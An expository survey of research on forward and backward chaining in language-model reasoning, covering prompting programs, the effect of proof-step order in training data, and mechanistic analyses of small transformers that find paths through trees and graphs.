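SymBa's solver starts with an empty database. Given the goal "Alan is cold", it fails and calls the language model, which searches the text for a fact or rule that could help. The model finds "All young people are cold" and translates it into the solver's notation. The solver checks that the rule's conclusion matches the goal, adds the rule and tries again. It must now prove "Alan is young", so it fails again and calls the model again. The solver selects what to prove next and does all the backtracking, so the model only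 finds and translates statements.

The table gives accuracy in percent with GPT-4 Turbo, and the cost of running 300 ProofWriter problems.

| Method | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | Family relations | School mathematics | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 70.5 | 96.8 | 84.5 | 94.2 | $8 |
| Least-to-most | 71.5 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 60.6 | $47 |
| LAMBADA | 69.7 | 96.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 | $222 |
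| SymBa | 79.8 | 96.3 | 84.3 | 63.8 | $27 |

LAMBADA no longer did better than chain of thought here, although it cost almost 28 times as much. SymBa did better than both on ProofWriter, but it was no better than chain of thought on PrOntoQA or family relations and was far worse on school mathematics.

Lee and Hwang used a newer model than the 2022 comparison and a different version of ProofWriter, in which anything that the statements fail to prove counts as false. If a rule requires that someone is *not* young, for example, the condition holds when nothing shows that they are. LAMBADA returns "unknown" in this situation and so cannot use the rule, which probably explains much of its poor performance on proofs that involve negation. Lee and Hwang report that it solved 4.7 percent of these, but combining that figure with their results for the other problems gives an overall score of about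 62 percent, not the 69.7 they report.

Their chain-of-thought prompts for ProofWriter also started with the goal and worked down to the facts, although Kazemi and colleagues had found that proofs in this order were much worse. The table therefore contains no forward method for ProofWriter and doesn't show which direction is better there.

Lee and Hwang then disabled parts of the solver. Without backtracking, accuracy fell by about 14 points on family relations but by only 3.5 on ProofWriter. When the solver no longer carried variable values from one subgoal to the next, accuracy fell by 16 points on family relations and to zero on arithmetic, but did not fall on ProofWriter. The components that earlier programs omitted evidently matter a lot for some problems but very little for the kind on which Kazemi and colleagues tested LAMBADA.

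The model's failure to find relevant rules was a larger obstacle, and neither forward nor backward search can use a rule the model misses. In a separate test on ProofWriter, the model found 92 percent of the relevant rules that named a particular individual, but only 51 percent of those that were general, like "if someone is red, then they are round".

### HBLR and reasoning models

Translating every sentence into logic also has risks. When GPT-4 translated problems for a conventional solver, 83 percent of the answers were right on ProofWriter but only 43 percent on AR-LSAT, a collection of puzzles from the American law school admission test. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and proposes HBLR, a program that translates only the sentences it can translate with confidence, leaves the rest in English and uses no solver.

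HBLR takes the conclusion as its first hypothesis. In each round, the model reasons from the current hypothesis and the premises to a new statement. If this statement settles the question, the program stops. Otherwise, the statement becomes the next hypothesis. The program also checks for faulty steps and has the model redo them.

The published pseudocode is less complete than LAMBADA's. It keeps only one hypothesis at a time, so it doesn't show how the program handles a rule with two conditions or returns to an earlier fork. It also doesn't specify how each new statement must relate to the previous one. For the reasoning to be valid, a new statement can serve as a subgoal only if proving it would be enough to prove the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is "Fae is a dog" and Fae is actually a cat. The hypothesis implies that Fae is a carnivore, and the premises imply this too, but proving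 it doesn't prove that Fae is a dog.

Li and colleagues ran a comparison that comes closer to isolating direction than the earlier ones. They kept the translation and the checking of steps, but replaced the backward rounds with a forward chain of thought. With GPT-4, the backward version scored 4 to 8 points higher on all five tests. The largest difference was on ProofWriter, where it scored 89 percent and the forward version scored 81. This supports the backward direction, although the two versions also differ in structure, because the backward version updates a hypothesis round by round and the forward version writes an ordinary chain.

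They also tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the ordinary language model V3 and the reasoning model R1. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | V3, chain of thought | V3, HBLR | R1, chain of thought | R1, HBLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 97.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| ProofWriter | 56.8 | 89.5 | 86.3 | 92.3 |
| FOLIO | 74.6 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 95.6 |
| LogicalDeduction | 72.7 | 92.6 | 86.5 | 99.6 |
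| AR-LSAT | 42.5 | 46.7 | 76.9 | 86.5 |

On average, HBLR added 14 points for V3 and 6 for R1. The gain fell most sharply on ProofWriter, from 33 points to 6. R1 with a plain chain of thought nearly matched V3 with HBLR. AR-LSAT is the exception, with the gain growing from 4 points to almost 10. Its puzzles require finding which arrangements satisfy a set of conditions, so the improvement may come more from translating and checking than from working backward.

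Using a solver helped R1 even less. Logic-LM, which translates the whole problem and leaves the reasoning to a solver, scored 84 percent on ProofWriter and 73 percent on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people. R1 scored higher on both with a chain of thought. A solver lowers the score once a model makes more mistakes in translation than in reasoning.

R1 dates from January 2025, and later reasoning models have less to gain from a prompting program. Even small models are now nearly perfect on PrOntoQA, so a program can add almost nothing there. None of these papers tests its program on a 2026 model, but splitting the work into separate calls probably adds little accuracy for the strongest 2026 models on proofs of about five hops. Kazemi and colleagues expected this in 2022, when they wrote that stronger models would need the work divided less finely.

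Programs like SymBa make proofs easier to check, whether or not they raise accuracy. The solver accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the translated statements, so a person can check the proof by comparing those statements with the original text, without checking the reasoning.

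## Training models to write proofs forward or backward

LAMBADA and the programs that followed it control the direction of reasoning from outside the model and leave the model unchanged. Researchers can instead set the direction through the training text, by training identical networks on the same problems and proof steps, with the steps written in opposite orders.

### Family puzzles with four kinds of proof

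Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, ran such a comparison on small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They used CLUTRR, a program that generates puzzles about family relations. One puzzle states three facts:

1. Natasha is a granddaughter of Betty.
2. Gregorio is a brother of Natasha.
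3. Florence is a sister of Gregorio.

The model has to say how Florence is related to Betty. This is a level 3 puzzle, with three facts and a two-step solution. In general, a level k puzzle has k facts and takes k − 1 steps. The facts form a single chain between the two people in the question, and the solution uses all of them, so working forward or backward never leads into irrelevant branches.

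The training set had 300,000 puzzles of levels 2, 4 and 6, and the test covered levels 2 to 10. Each training example gave the story, the question, a proof and the answer, in that order. The proofs came in four forms:

- **Short forward.** Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, so Gregorio is Betty's grandson. Florence is Gregorio's sister and Gregorio is Betty's grandson, so Florence is Betty's granddaughter.
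- **Short backward.** The same two sentences in the opposite order.
- **Long forward.** The proof combines every pair of facts that a rule covers until the answer appears. Here it also derives that Florence is Natasha's sister, which makes three steps, one of them unnecessary.
- **Long backward.** The sentences of the long forward proof in the opposite order.

A fifth model learned to write "none" instead of a proof and then give the answer.

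Models trained on backward proofs generally answered more accurately than those trained on forward proofs, except with long proofs on stories that crowd workers had written in more natural language. On stories made from fixed sentence templates, the model that wrote no proof tended to be the most accurate. Forward proofs, however, were valid more often than backward ones, and long proofs were valid more often than short ones.

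On the template stories, all the models except the one trained on short forward proofs also answered well at levels 3 and 5, which were not in the training set. None did well beyond level 6. Their proofs were worse than their answers and were rarely valid at any level missing from the training set.

### The answer in the first line

Gontier and colleagues attribute the mismatch to where the answer appears in the proof. A backward proof gives the answer, that Florence is Betty's granddaughter, in its first sentence. The model then only has to copy it after the proof, and a mistake in a later sentence does no harm. In a forward proof the answer comes last, so a mistake in any earlier step can make it wrong.

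In another test, the researchers supplied the correct proof and asked only for the answer, and models still did better with backward proofs. The answer's position in a backward proof depends only on the length of the story, while in a forward proof it also depends on the number of steps. Accuracy fell on longer puzzles even though the model could copy the answer from the proof.

These backward proofs are finished proofs written in reverse order, not records of a backward search. Their first line uses the fact that Gregorio is Betty's grandson, which is only derived in the next line. A backward chainer would not have derived this fact yet. To relate Florence to Betty, it might start with the subgoal of finding how Gregorio is related to Betty, and fill in that relation once it had solved the subgoal.

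A model that writes the reversed proof states the answer in its first line, so it has to work out the answer before writing any of the proof, just like the model that writes no proof. This probably explains why both kinds of model answered well. It also fits Kazemi and colleagues' later prompting result, in which backward chains of thought left the answers about as accurate but made the proofs much worse.

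The main experiments used networks with five layers and about 3 million parameters. A network with 145 million parameters did almost no better. Even when it wrote short backward proofs, it did not beat the smaller network that wrote no proofs. Gontier and colleagues warn that a model may produce its proof separately from the computation behind its answer, so users could wrongly believe that the proof explains the answer.

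### A star with five arms

In the reversed proofs, the first line is the hard one. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that isolates this difficulty. The network has to find a path through a star-shaped graph such as this one:

```
40 → 12 → 77 →  5 → 63
40 → 91 → 33 →  8 → 20
40 → 58 →  2 → 46 → 71
40 → 17 → 84 → 29 → 95
40 → 66 → 50 →  3 → 38
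```

The input lists the 20 connections in random order, then the start (40) and the goal (71). The correct answer is the path 40, 58, 2, 46, 71. Every example has new numbers, so the network cannot memorise the paths.

The centre has five possible first steps, and nothing indicates which one is right. A forward search may have to follow all five arms and visit 20 nodes. A backward search from the goal, 71, has only one option at each step, because only 46 points to 71, only 2 to 46, only 58 to 2, and only 40 to 58.

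The researchers trained three networks on 200,000 examples each. GPT-Mini is a small transformer trained from scratch, GPT-2 Large is a transformer already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba has a different design. The table shows the percentage of correct paths on new five-armed stars.

| Network | Written from centre to goal | Written from goal to centre | Centre to goal, all nodes predicted together |
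|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Mini | 19.1 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Mamba | 20.2 | 99.1 | 0 |

In the first column, the networks did no better than picking an arm at random. They scored about 49 percent with two arms of the same length and 8 to 10 percent with ten arms, even though they had reached perfect accuracy on training graphs of the same shape as the test graphs.

### How correct prefixes hide the first choice

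During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens rather than from its own output, a method called teacher forcing. To predict the node after 58, the model is given "40, 58" and only has to find the connection that starts with 58. It can find the rest of the path the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

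Only the choice of 58 requires a search. Once the network has learned the lookup, it learns nothing more from the later nodes, and the only remaining signal is whether it got the first step right. To get that step right reliably, it has to trace 71 back to 46, 46 to 2, and 2 to 58 before it writes anything. Learning only one or two of these three lookups doesn't help, because the result is still wrong. If each lookup had ten candidate operations, only one combination in 1,000 would work, and each extra node on the arm would multiply the number of combinations by ten.

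To check that the networks had learned the shortcut, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. On five-armed stars, all three networks followed the arm containing that node to its end at least 99.5 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

Reversing the target removes the hard choice. The network writes 71, 46, 2, 58, 40 and finds each node with one lookup from the node before it. Because the written path records the search, the network never has to complete several lookups in a single pass.

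The star graph's design makes the backward direction easier. If the arrows pointed inward, from the tips of the arms to a goal at the centre, the forward path would be forced and the reversed answer would begin with the one-in-five choice. The result therefore shows that networks learn best when each step follows easily from the text before it, as it does in backward order on the original graph.

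### Predicting the whole path at once

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried keeping the forward order but replacing the correct path in the input with identical placeholder tokens, so the network had to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned to do this on five-armed star graphs. During training, it became accurate on the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests that it worked back from the goal even though its output ran forward. This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured accuracy at each position and did not examine the network's layers.

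This fix was unreliable. It worked for GPT-Mini only on the simplest graph, never worked for Mamba, and failed for GPT-2 Large when the star had twenty arms or two very long ones. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, a 2024 reply, also notes that the method worked inconsistently, but counts its successes as evidence that teacher forcing is the problem.

Another reply, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), describes it as an open question whether teacher forcing can teach models of the standard design to solve the star task, even though they can represent a solution.

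*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that a model which has not learned the first choice will get it wrong and may then make a cascade of errors. But on the star, GPT-Mini almost always completed the path when the researchers supplied the correct first node, even on very long arms. A wrong answer consists of one bad choice followed by correct lookups along the wrong arm, much like the valid but misleading steps in InstructGPT's proofs.

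Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they note that a model may already have learned path-finding from other data. The failure applies to models that have to write the first step immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can easily avoid the problem by listing the path from the goal back to the start and then copying it in reverse.

### The better order can be either one

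*Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training in Proof Generation* (An, Imani and colleagues, 2024) tests the order of proof steps on two tasks and argues that the best order for training puts everything that helps to find a step before that step.

Their first task was proving theorems of propositional logic in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A Lean proof of this kind is a list of commands known as tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays what remains to be proved. One of the theorems has, in simplified form, the structure "if p, then if a contradiction holds, then q and r". The proof goes like this:

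1. Assume p. It remains to prove the rest of the statement.
2. Assume the contradiction. It remains to prove "q and r".
3. Split this into two subgoals, q and r.
4. Prove q from the contradiction, since anything follows from one.
5. Prove r in the same way.

An and colleagues call this the sequential order. It is a form of backward chaining because the tactics break the theorem into subgoals. Their reversed version starts with step 5, so it uses a contradiction that no earlier line has introduced.

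They trained two copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on 20,000 theorems, one copy for each order, and tested both on 1,000 new theorems. The copy trained on the sequential order did better. The paper's summary gives the difference as 11 percent, while its main text gives 20 percent for the share of theorems that the model's tactics proved. The other order lists the same goal-directed steps from last to first, so it is not forward chaining.

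The second task was to multiply two four-digit numbers and prove the result. For 2198 × 1589, the sequential proof works forward from the given numbers. It splits them into thousands, hundreds, tens and units, multiplies the parts, and adds the products in stages to get 3,492,622. The researchers compared this order with two others. One reversed the steps but kept the answer at the end, and the other put the answer first, followed by the reversed steps.

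Gemma-2B, a model from Google, and Llama-2-7B were trained on a million multiplications in each order. The sequential order was by far the most efficient. The models solved only a few test problems when trained with the steps reversed, and none when trained with the answer first. A version of Gemma-2B trained from scratch showed the same pattern, so habits learned from ordinary text cannot be the main cause of the difference.

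So the better order ran backward from the goal in logic and forward from the given numbers in arithmetic. These orders worked, as did the successful one in the star-graph task, because they let the model produce each step from the preceding text. The orders that failed required it to state results before it had derived them.

Gemma-2B also learned the sequential proofs more slowly if it had first spent 50,000 training steps on the version with reversed steps. By contrast, a person who knew a proof backward would presumably find it easier to learn it forward.

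An and colleagues suspect that published mathematics has a similar problem. To show that x² + 4x + 5 is always positive, a textbook might rewrite it as x² + 4x + 4 + 1, then as (x + 2)² + 1, then point out that a square is never negative. Each line follows from the one before, but the reason for splitting 5 into 4 + 1 appears only at the end, because the writer chose that step with the final form in mind.

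Of the 57 nontrivial proofs in two chapters of a graduate analysis textbook, the paper lists nine that present the key theorem too late. (This is 16 percent, although the paper gives 17.3.) The paper includes no experiment that retrains a model on reordered textbook proofs, so it doesn't show that moving the key theorem earlier would help.

### LEDOM, a model that predicts text in reverse

All of these models still produce text from left to right. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reversed this in *LEDOM*, a model that predicts each token from the tokens that come after it. They trained versions with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens, along with ordinary models of the same design on the same data. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of prediction direction, which few of the other experiments do.

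The 7-billion-parameter LEDOM scored lower than its forward counterpart on all nine benchmarks. The table shows five of them, in percent.

| Test | Forward model | LEDOM |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 57.3 | 39.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) | 65.7 | 37.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 67.1 | 62.4 |

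The smaller LEDOM did slightly better than its counterpart on two of the nine, including BoolQ.

The result on school mathematics is weak evidence about backward chaining. LEDOM received the question first and then wrote its solution from the last word to the first, so it had to state the final answer before the calculations that lead to it, as in the answer-first multiplication proofs.

Even on other text, predicting in reverse differs from backward chaining, which works back from a goal. Given the sentence "That is why Mike gave up his job and started his own business", LEDOM performs abduction by generating an invented explanation, that Mike had worked at a bank and did not enjoy it.

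Yin and colleagues found a use for LEDOM as a judge of other models' answers. A forward model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and LEDOM estimates how probable the question is, given each solution. The program then picks the solution with the highest combined score:

score = P_forward(solution | question)^(1−λ) × P_reverse(question | solution)^λ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of LEDOM's estimate. If both models were perfect, the combined score would be equivalent, by Bayes' theorem, to the forward probability with a penalty for solutions that are likely whatever the question. A solution that ignores a condition in the problem should score badly, because it gives LEDOM less information for reconstructing that condition.

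On 500 competition problems, this method improved three mathematics models by 1.0 to 2.8 points over their single best-guess solutions. The largest gains were on much smaller tests. DeepSeekMath rose from 12.5 to 27.5 percent on the AMC competition, or six more problems out of 40. QwenMath rose from 16.7 to 23.3 percent on AIME, or two more out of 30.

The researchers trained LEDOM further on 100,000 mathematics examples before using it to score solutions. They compared its choices only with a single best-guess solution and with a random pick from the 64, so the gain could come from the extra mathematics, from having any sensible way to choose, or from the reverse direction. To help separate these explanations, they could also have tested an ordinary model trained on the same examples, which could estimate the probability of the question if the question came after the solution. A simpler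 comparison would be to take the most common answer among the 64.

### Fine-tuning for reverse thinking

Other researchers start with existing reasoning models and train them to work backward. In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to turn mathematics problems into three kinds of new problems. In the first kind, the solver is given the answer and must find a missing condition, as in the problems with a number blanked out. In the second, the solver is given an intermediate result and must find what would produce it, and in the third, the solver must find the mistake in a faulty solution. The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 write the solutions, instructing it to start from the target and work back to the known conditions.

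The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on these solutions, mixed with some forward ones, starting with the easy problems and then moving to the hard ones. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning. A separate classifier classified each problem by the direction that suited it, and the reward depended partly on whether the model began with the matching marker, forward or backward. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics tests, including one made up of the researchers' own backward problems.

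| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 64.6 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.9 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7 | 82.0 | 84.7 |

The weakest model gained the most. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on backward solutions slightly lowered its average score, and its improvement came from reinforcement learning. The larger Qwen3-14B gained only half a point overall.

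Besides changing the direction, reinforcement learning added more mathematics problems and rewarded short solutions. A correct solution received a reward of cos(πL/2M), where L is its length and M the maximum length. The reward is close to 1 for a very short solution and 0.71 for one half the maximum length. The average length of Qwen3-8B's solutions fell from 6,571 tokens to 4,106.

Shorter reasoning can raise accuracy by itself, because the test cut solutions off at about 16,000 tokens. On AIME, Qwen3-8B used more than 12,000 tokens on average before training, so some attempts probably reached the limit. The results by stage don't include a model that received the same training with only forward solutions, so they don't separate the effect of direction from the effects of extra training and shorter reasoning.

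Liu and colleagues also selected 171 ordinary test problems that they judged easier to solve backward. Qwen3-8B's average score on these rose from 77.3 to 84.7 percent. But the average gives equal weight to three sets of very different sizes, and about three quarters of the gain comes from the AIME set. Judging from the scores, that set has only 12 problems, and the model solved two more of them than before.

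After training, the 14-billion-parameter model worked backward on 12 percent of school problems and 79 percent of the problems designed to be solved backward. It therefore learned roughly which problems the researchers considered suited to working backward, but this doesn't establish that working backward solved them.

### Repairing the middle of a proof

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair*, train a model to fill gaps in solutions. An ordinary model first writes a complete solution. A checking program finds the first faulty step, then looks for the next correct step after it. The repair model writes the part in between.

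Normally the model could not see the step after a gap while writing the missing part, so the researchers first give it the question, the last correct step before the gap and the correct step after it. The model then writes forward from the earlier step toward the later one, which makes this goal-directed search without backward chaining.

The model first learned from solutions with a section removed, then from pairs of attempts to bridge a gap, one that passed the checking program and one that failed. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the full system scored 53.7 percent. The best competitor, Qwen2.5-72B taking a majority vote over several solutions, scored 47.3 percent, but it had neither the extra training nor a program to check its steps.

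The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the system:

| Version | Accuracy on the hardest MATH problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 53.7 |
| A single repair pass | 52.7 |
| Different ordering of the parts in the input | 50.9 |
| Without the training on pairs | 49.8 |
| Language model instead of checking program to judge the pairs | 46.2 |

Performance dropped most when a language model replaced the checking program as the judge. The system then did worse than it did with no training on pairs at all, so reliable feedback evidently accounts for much of the gain. None of these versions directly tests whether having the later step as a target helps the repair model, because none removes that step from its input.

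Cheng and colleagues varied how far away the model's target was. Accuracy was highest when the target was the nearest correct step, and fell to 52.4 percent with the second-nearest and 50.8 percent with the third. A nearby target may guide the model better, but it also leaves fewer steps to write.

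## How small transformers find paths through trees and graphs

Comparing training texts shows which written order a network learns more easily, but the network may still compute in another direction internally. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers to find paths and traced the computation layer by layer. Finding a path is the same as finding a proof when every rule has one condition. Each statement is a node, each rule is an arrow from its condition to its conclusion, and the proof is a path from the known fact to the goal.

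### A network that writes forward and computes backward

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 random trees, each with 16 nodes and at most two children per node. The input listed the tree's 15 connections in random order, then the goal, which was always a leaf (a node without children), and then the root. The transformer had to write the path from the root to the goal without any intermediate reasoning. It got the whole path right for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees, and there are far too many possible trees for it to have memorised them.

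Here is a smaller tree with root 9 and goal 1:

```
9 → 4     4 → 2     4 → 11
9 → 7     7 → 5     5 → 13     13 → 1
```

The network must write node 7 first, not node 4. Both are children of the root and have children of their own, so the network has to connect one of them with the goal before it writes anything.

The network does this with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions in the text. A head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at other positions and copies mostly from those that match. This network has one head per layer. The table shows what the heads add to the last position of the input, which holds the root.

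| Layer | What the head does | Added to the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the goal | 1 |
| 2 | Finds the connection that ends in 1 | 13 |
| 3 | Finds the connection that ends in 13 | 5 |
| 4 | Finds the connection that ends in 5 | 7 |
| 5 | Finds the connection that ends in 7 | 9 |
| 6 | Stops climbing, because the root has turned up | Nothing further up |

The last position now holds the whole route from the goal up to 9, and the node just below 9 on this route is 7. The network writes 7, then searches up from the goal again to find the node below 7, and so on. The output reads 9, 7, 5, 13, 1, but each choice comes from a search that starts at the goal, 1.

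The first layer's head also copies the first node of every connection in the list to the position of the second, and the lookups depend on this. The position of the 1 in "13 → 1" then also holds 13, so a later head can match on 1 and copy 13. Brinkmann and colleagues call the later heads deduction heads. If A came just before B earlier in the text and B comes up again, a deduction head copies A. This reverses a better-known pattern, the induction head, which copies B when A comes up again.

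The researchers checked the copying with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a given piece of information from the network's vectors. At the position of a connection's second node, a probe for the whole connection scored 0.11 before the first layer and a perfect 1.00 after it.

### Causal scrubbing

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Causal scrubbing tests whether the network uses it by swapping parts of the computation that should be interchangeable if a hypothesis is right.

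Here the hypothesis is that the head in layer 4 passes on the node three steps above the goal and nothing else that matters. In the example this node is 7. The researchers would take a second tree that also has 7 three steps above its goal but may differ everywhere else, run the network on it, and put the output of its layer-4 head into the run on the first tree. If the hypothesis is right, the prediction should hardly change. They measured the effect like this:

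recovered performance = (loss after the swap − loss of a uniform guess) / (normal loss − loss of a uniform guess)

The loss is low when the network gives the correct node a high probability. With this network's 35 possible tokens, a uniform guess has a loss of about 3.56. For example, if the normal loss were 0.02 and the swap raised it to 0.09, the recovered performance would be (3.56 − 0.09) / (3.56 − 0.02), or 98 percent.

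The actual figure was close to 100 percent for paths of up to L − 1 steps, where L is the number of layers. The limit here is five steps, because the first layer prepares the connections and each of the other five can climb one level. On longer paths, the hypothesis still described the first four layers well. But swapping the outputs of the heads in the last two layers made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so those heads must do something else there.

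### Paths longer than five steps

A path through 16 nodes can have up to 15 steps. For the longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes, at positions that Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. The network no longer needs the original content of these positions, such as a comma or a node it has already copied elsewhere, so it can use them as working memory.

Suppose the path is A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H, with goal H. After layer 4, the last position has climbed from H to E. If a register token started at E, it has climbed to B in the same three layers. The two partial paths meet at E, so the last position can use the second one to jump to B, the node the model should output next.

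A probe could read these partial paths from the register tokens with a score of 0.93. The researchers also replaced the contents of the register tokens with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, very little at five steps, and a large effect beyond that.

The register tokens start from nodes that are chosen without reference to the goal, although Brinkmann and colleagues call these nodes "subgoals". Each position in this network can draw only on earlier ones, and the goal comes after the list of connections. Each register token tends to start from the same node, whatever the tree looks like. The one at position 36 usually starts from node 6, but uses another if node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared. This part of the computation runs backward, from child to parent, but is not goal-directed.

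The network also has a shortcut for when climbing fails. If the goal is more than one step away, the next node on the path must have children, so leaves are poor candidates. The heads in the last two layers raise the score of each connection's first node and lower the score of its second, but they ignore connections that start at the current node. Suppose the current node has two children, 8 and 12, and only 8 has children of its own. Node 8's outgoing connections raise its score, while 12's score stays the same. Elsewhere in the tree, the increases and decreases roughly cancel for nodes with children, and the scores of leaves only fall. Node 8 therefore ends up with the highest score.

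This shortcut works best on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes left for side branches. When the researchers repeated the scrubbing experiment but left the contributions of the register tokens and the shortcut intact, they recovered most of the performance on paths of all lengths.

### A tree branches in only one direction

Every node in a tree except the root has exactly one parent, so a backward search has only one path to follow. A forward search from the root may have to visit all 15 other nodes. The network learned the easier direction. A control experiment could reverse all the arrows, so that the backward search would branch instead. Without such a control, the result shows that backward chaining can develop inside a network trained only on forward paths, but not that transformers are biased toward it.

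Backward search is as easy on Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs as on random trees, yet their networks could not learn to write the path forward unless they predicted all its nodes together. One likely reason is that all the arms in a training set had the same length, so learning a single lookup did not help. Random trees include some goals only one or two steps from the root, which a network can get right before it has learned to trace longer paths.

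The mechanism may also vary with the order of the list. The researchers trained the model on shuffled lists but analysed only lists that run from the leaves up to the root. Their preliminary look at other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

### Written steps in place of layers

A transformer that climbs the tree one level per layer needs many layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that one layer is enough for the same task if the transformer can write its intermediate steps. The transformer needs one attention head to go from the goal to the root, and that head repeatedly looks up the parent of the last node written.

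To produce the path from root to goal, the transformer needs two heads and about twice as many steps. It first writes the path backward, then copies that path in reverse. One head finds the next node while the other keeps track of the stage and changes direction at the root. The paper proves that ordinary gradient descent reaches both solutions from weights of zero, and that they work on unseen trees. The proof uses a simplified network and training text that already contains the backward path, so the result doesn't show that a network would discover the backward stage by itself.

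The search direction changes when the network is not given the tree. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, studies an agent that observes only its current node and whether that node is the goal, a wrong leaf or an inner node. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the goal. It can't work back from the goal because it isn't told where the goal is.

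The trained network searches forward and depth-first. One head tracks the branches it has tried at the current node, and the other detects a dead end and triggers a step back. Training used trees of depth one and then two, and the proof also covers deeper trees. If some branches are more likely to contain the goal and the reward shrinks with time, the network learns to try the most likely branches first.

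### Graphs that branch both ways

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used directed graphs without loops, in which a node can have several parents as well as several children. One of their examples corresponds to these rules about Alice:

1. If she has fur, she sheds.
2. If she is a mammal, she is warm-blooded.
3. If she is warm-blooded, she can shiver.
4. If she is a mammal, she has fur.
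5. If she is a bird, she is warm-blooded.

Suppose Alice is a mammal and the goal is to prove that she can shiver. Forward chaining branches at "mammal", which leads to both "fur" and "warm-blooded". Backward chaining branches at "warm-blooded", which follows from either "mammal" or "bird". The network has to output only the next step, "warm-blooded".

The difficulty of this choice depends on its lookahead, or how far the network has to search to identify the right step. The exact definition is:

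lookahead = min(length of the path to the goal, length of the longest wrong branch)

The lookahead is the smaller of the two lengths because a reasoner can identify the right step either by reaching the goal or by following every wrong branch to its end. For Alice, both lengths are two, so the lookahead is two. If the goal were ten steps away but the only wrong branch ended after one step, the lookahead would be one.

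The researchers trained networks with six layers on 883 million examples each, using three ways of generating graphs with up to 41 nodes:

- **Naïve.** Each node gets between one and four parents, picked at random from the nodes before it. The lookahead is usually one or two and practically never more than six.
- **Star.** These are like Bachmann and Nagarajan's stars, but the number and length of the arms vary between graphs.
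- **Balanced.** All lookaheads up to a maximum, 20 in the main experiment, are equally common. One chain leads from the start to the goal, and others of about the same length lead elsewhere. A chain leading into the start and some extra nodes with random connections make it harder to guess the answer from superficial features, such as how many arrows a node has.

The network trained on naïve graphs did poorly at larger lookaheads, including some in its training data, such as five. The one trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naïve ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds. Whether the same architecture learned to search therefore depended on its training examples.

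A network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12 also handled lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no larger ones.

### Path merging over four layers

According to Saparov and colleagues, these networks store a set of other nodes in the vector for each node. Depending on the version of the method, the set contains either the nodes that can be reached from that node or the nodes from which it can be reached. In each layer, the network finds a node at the edge of the set and adds that node's set to it, rather than climbing one level per layer. The researchers call this path merging.

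In a chain that runs from node 1 to node 9, the sets can grow like this:

| After layer | Stored at node 9, backward version | Stored at node 1, forward version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 and 8 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 5 to 8 | 2 to 5 |
| 4 | 1 to 8 | 2 to 9 |

In layer 3 of the backward version, node 9 adds node 7's set, which contains 5 and 6, to its own. In layer 4 it adds node 5's set, which contains 1 to 4. The other nodes' sets grow in the same way, so each layer has larger sets to add. The reach doubles from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 steps, while a deduction head adds only one step per layer.

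To test whether the trained networks work this way, the researchers changed the attention weights one at a time to see which affected the answer. They then altered the input to see what information each important weight depended on. Finally, they looked for an unbroken series of merges linking every node on the correct path to the output. Across 2,000 graphs, they found one for almost all examples in the trained networks, but not in a network with random weights.

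The networks often merged smaller sets than the largest available. They had more layers than they needed, so training did not require every merge to be as large as possible. Saparov and colleagues think this is why the network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 failed above 14.

### Which way do the sets run?

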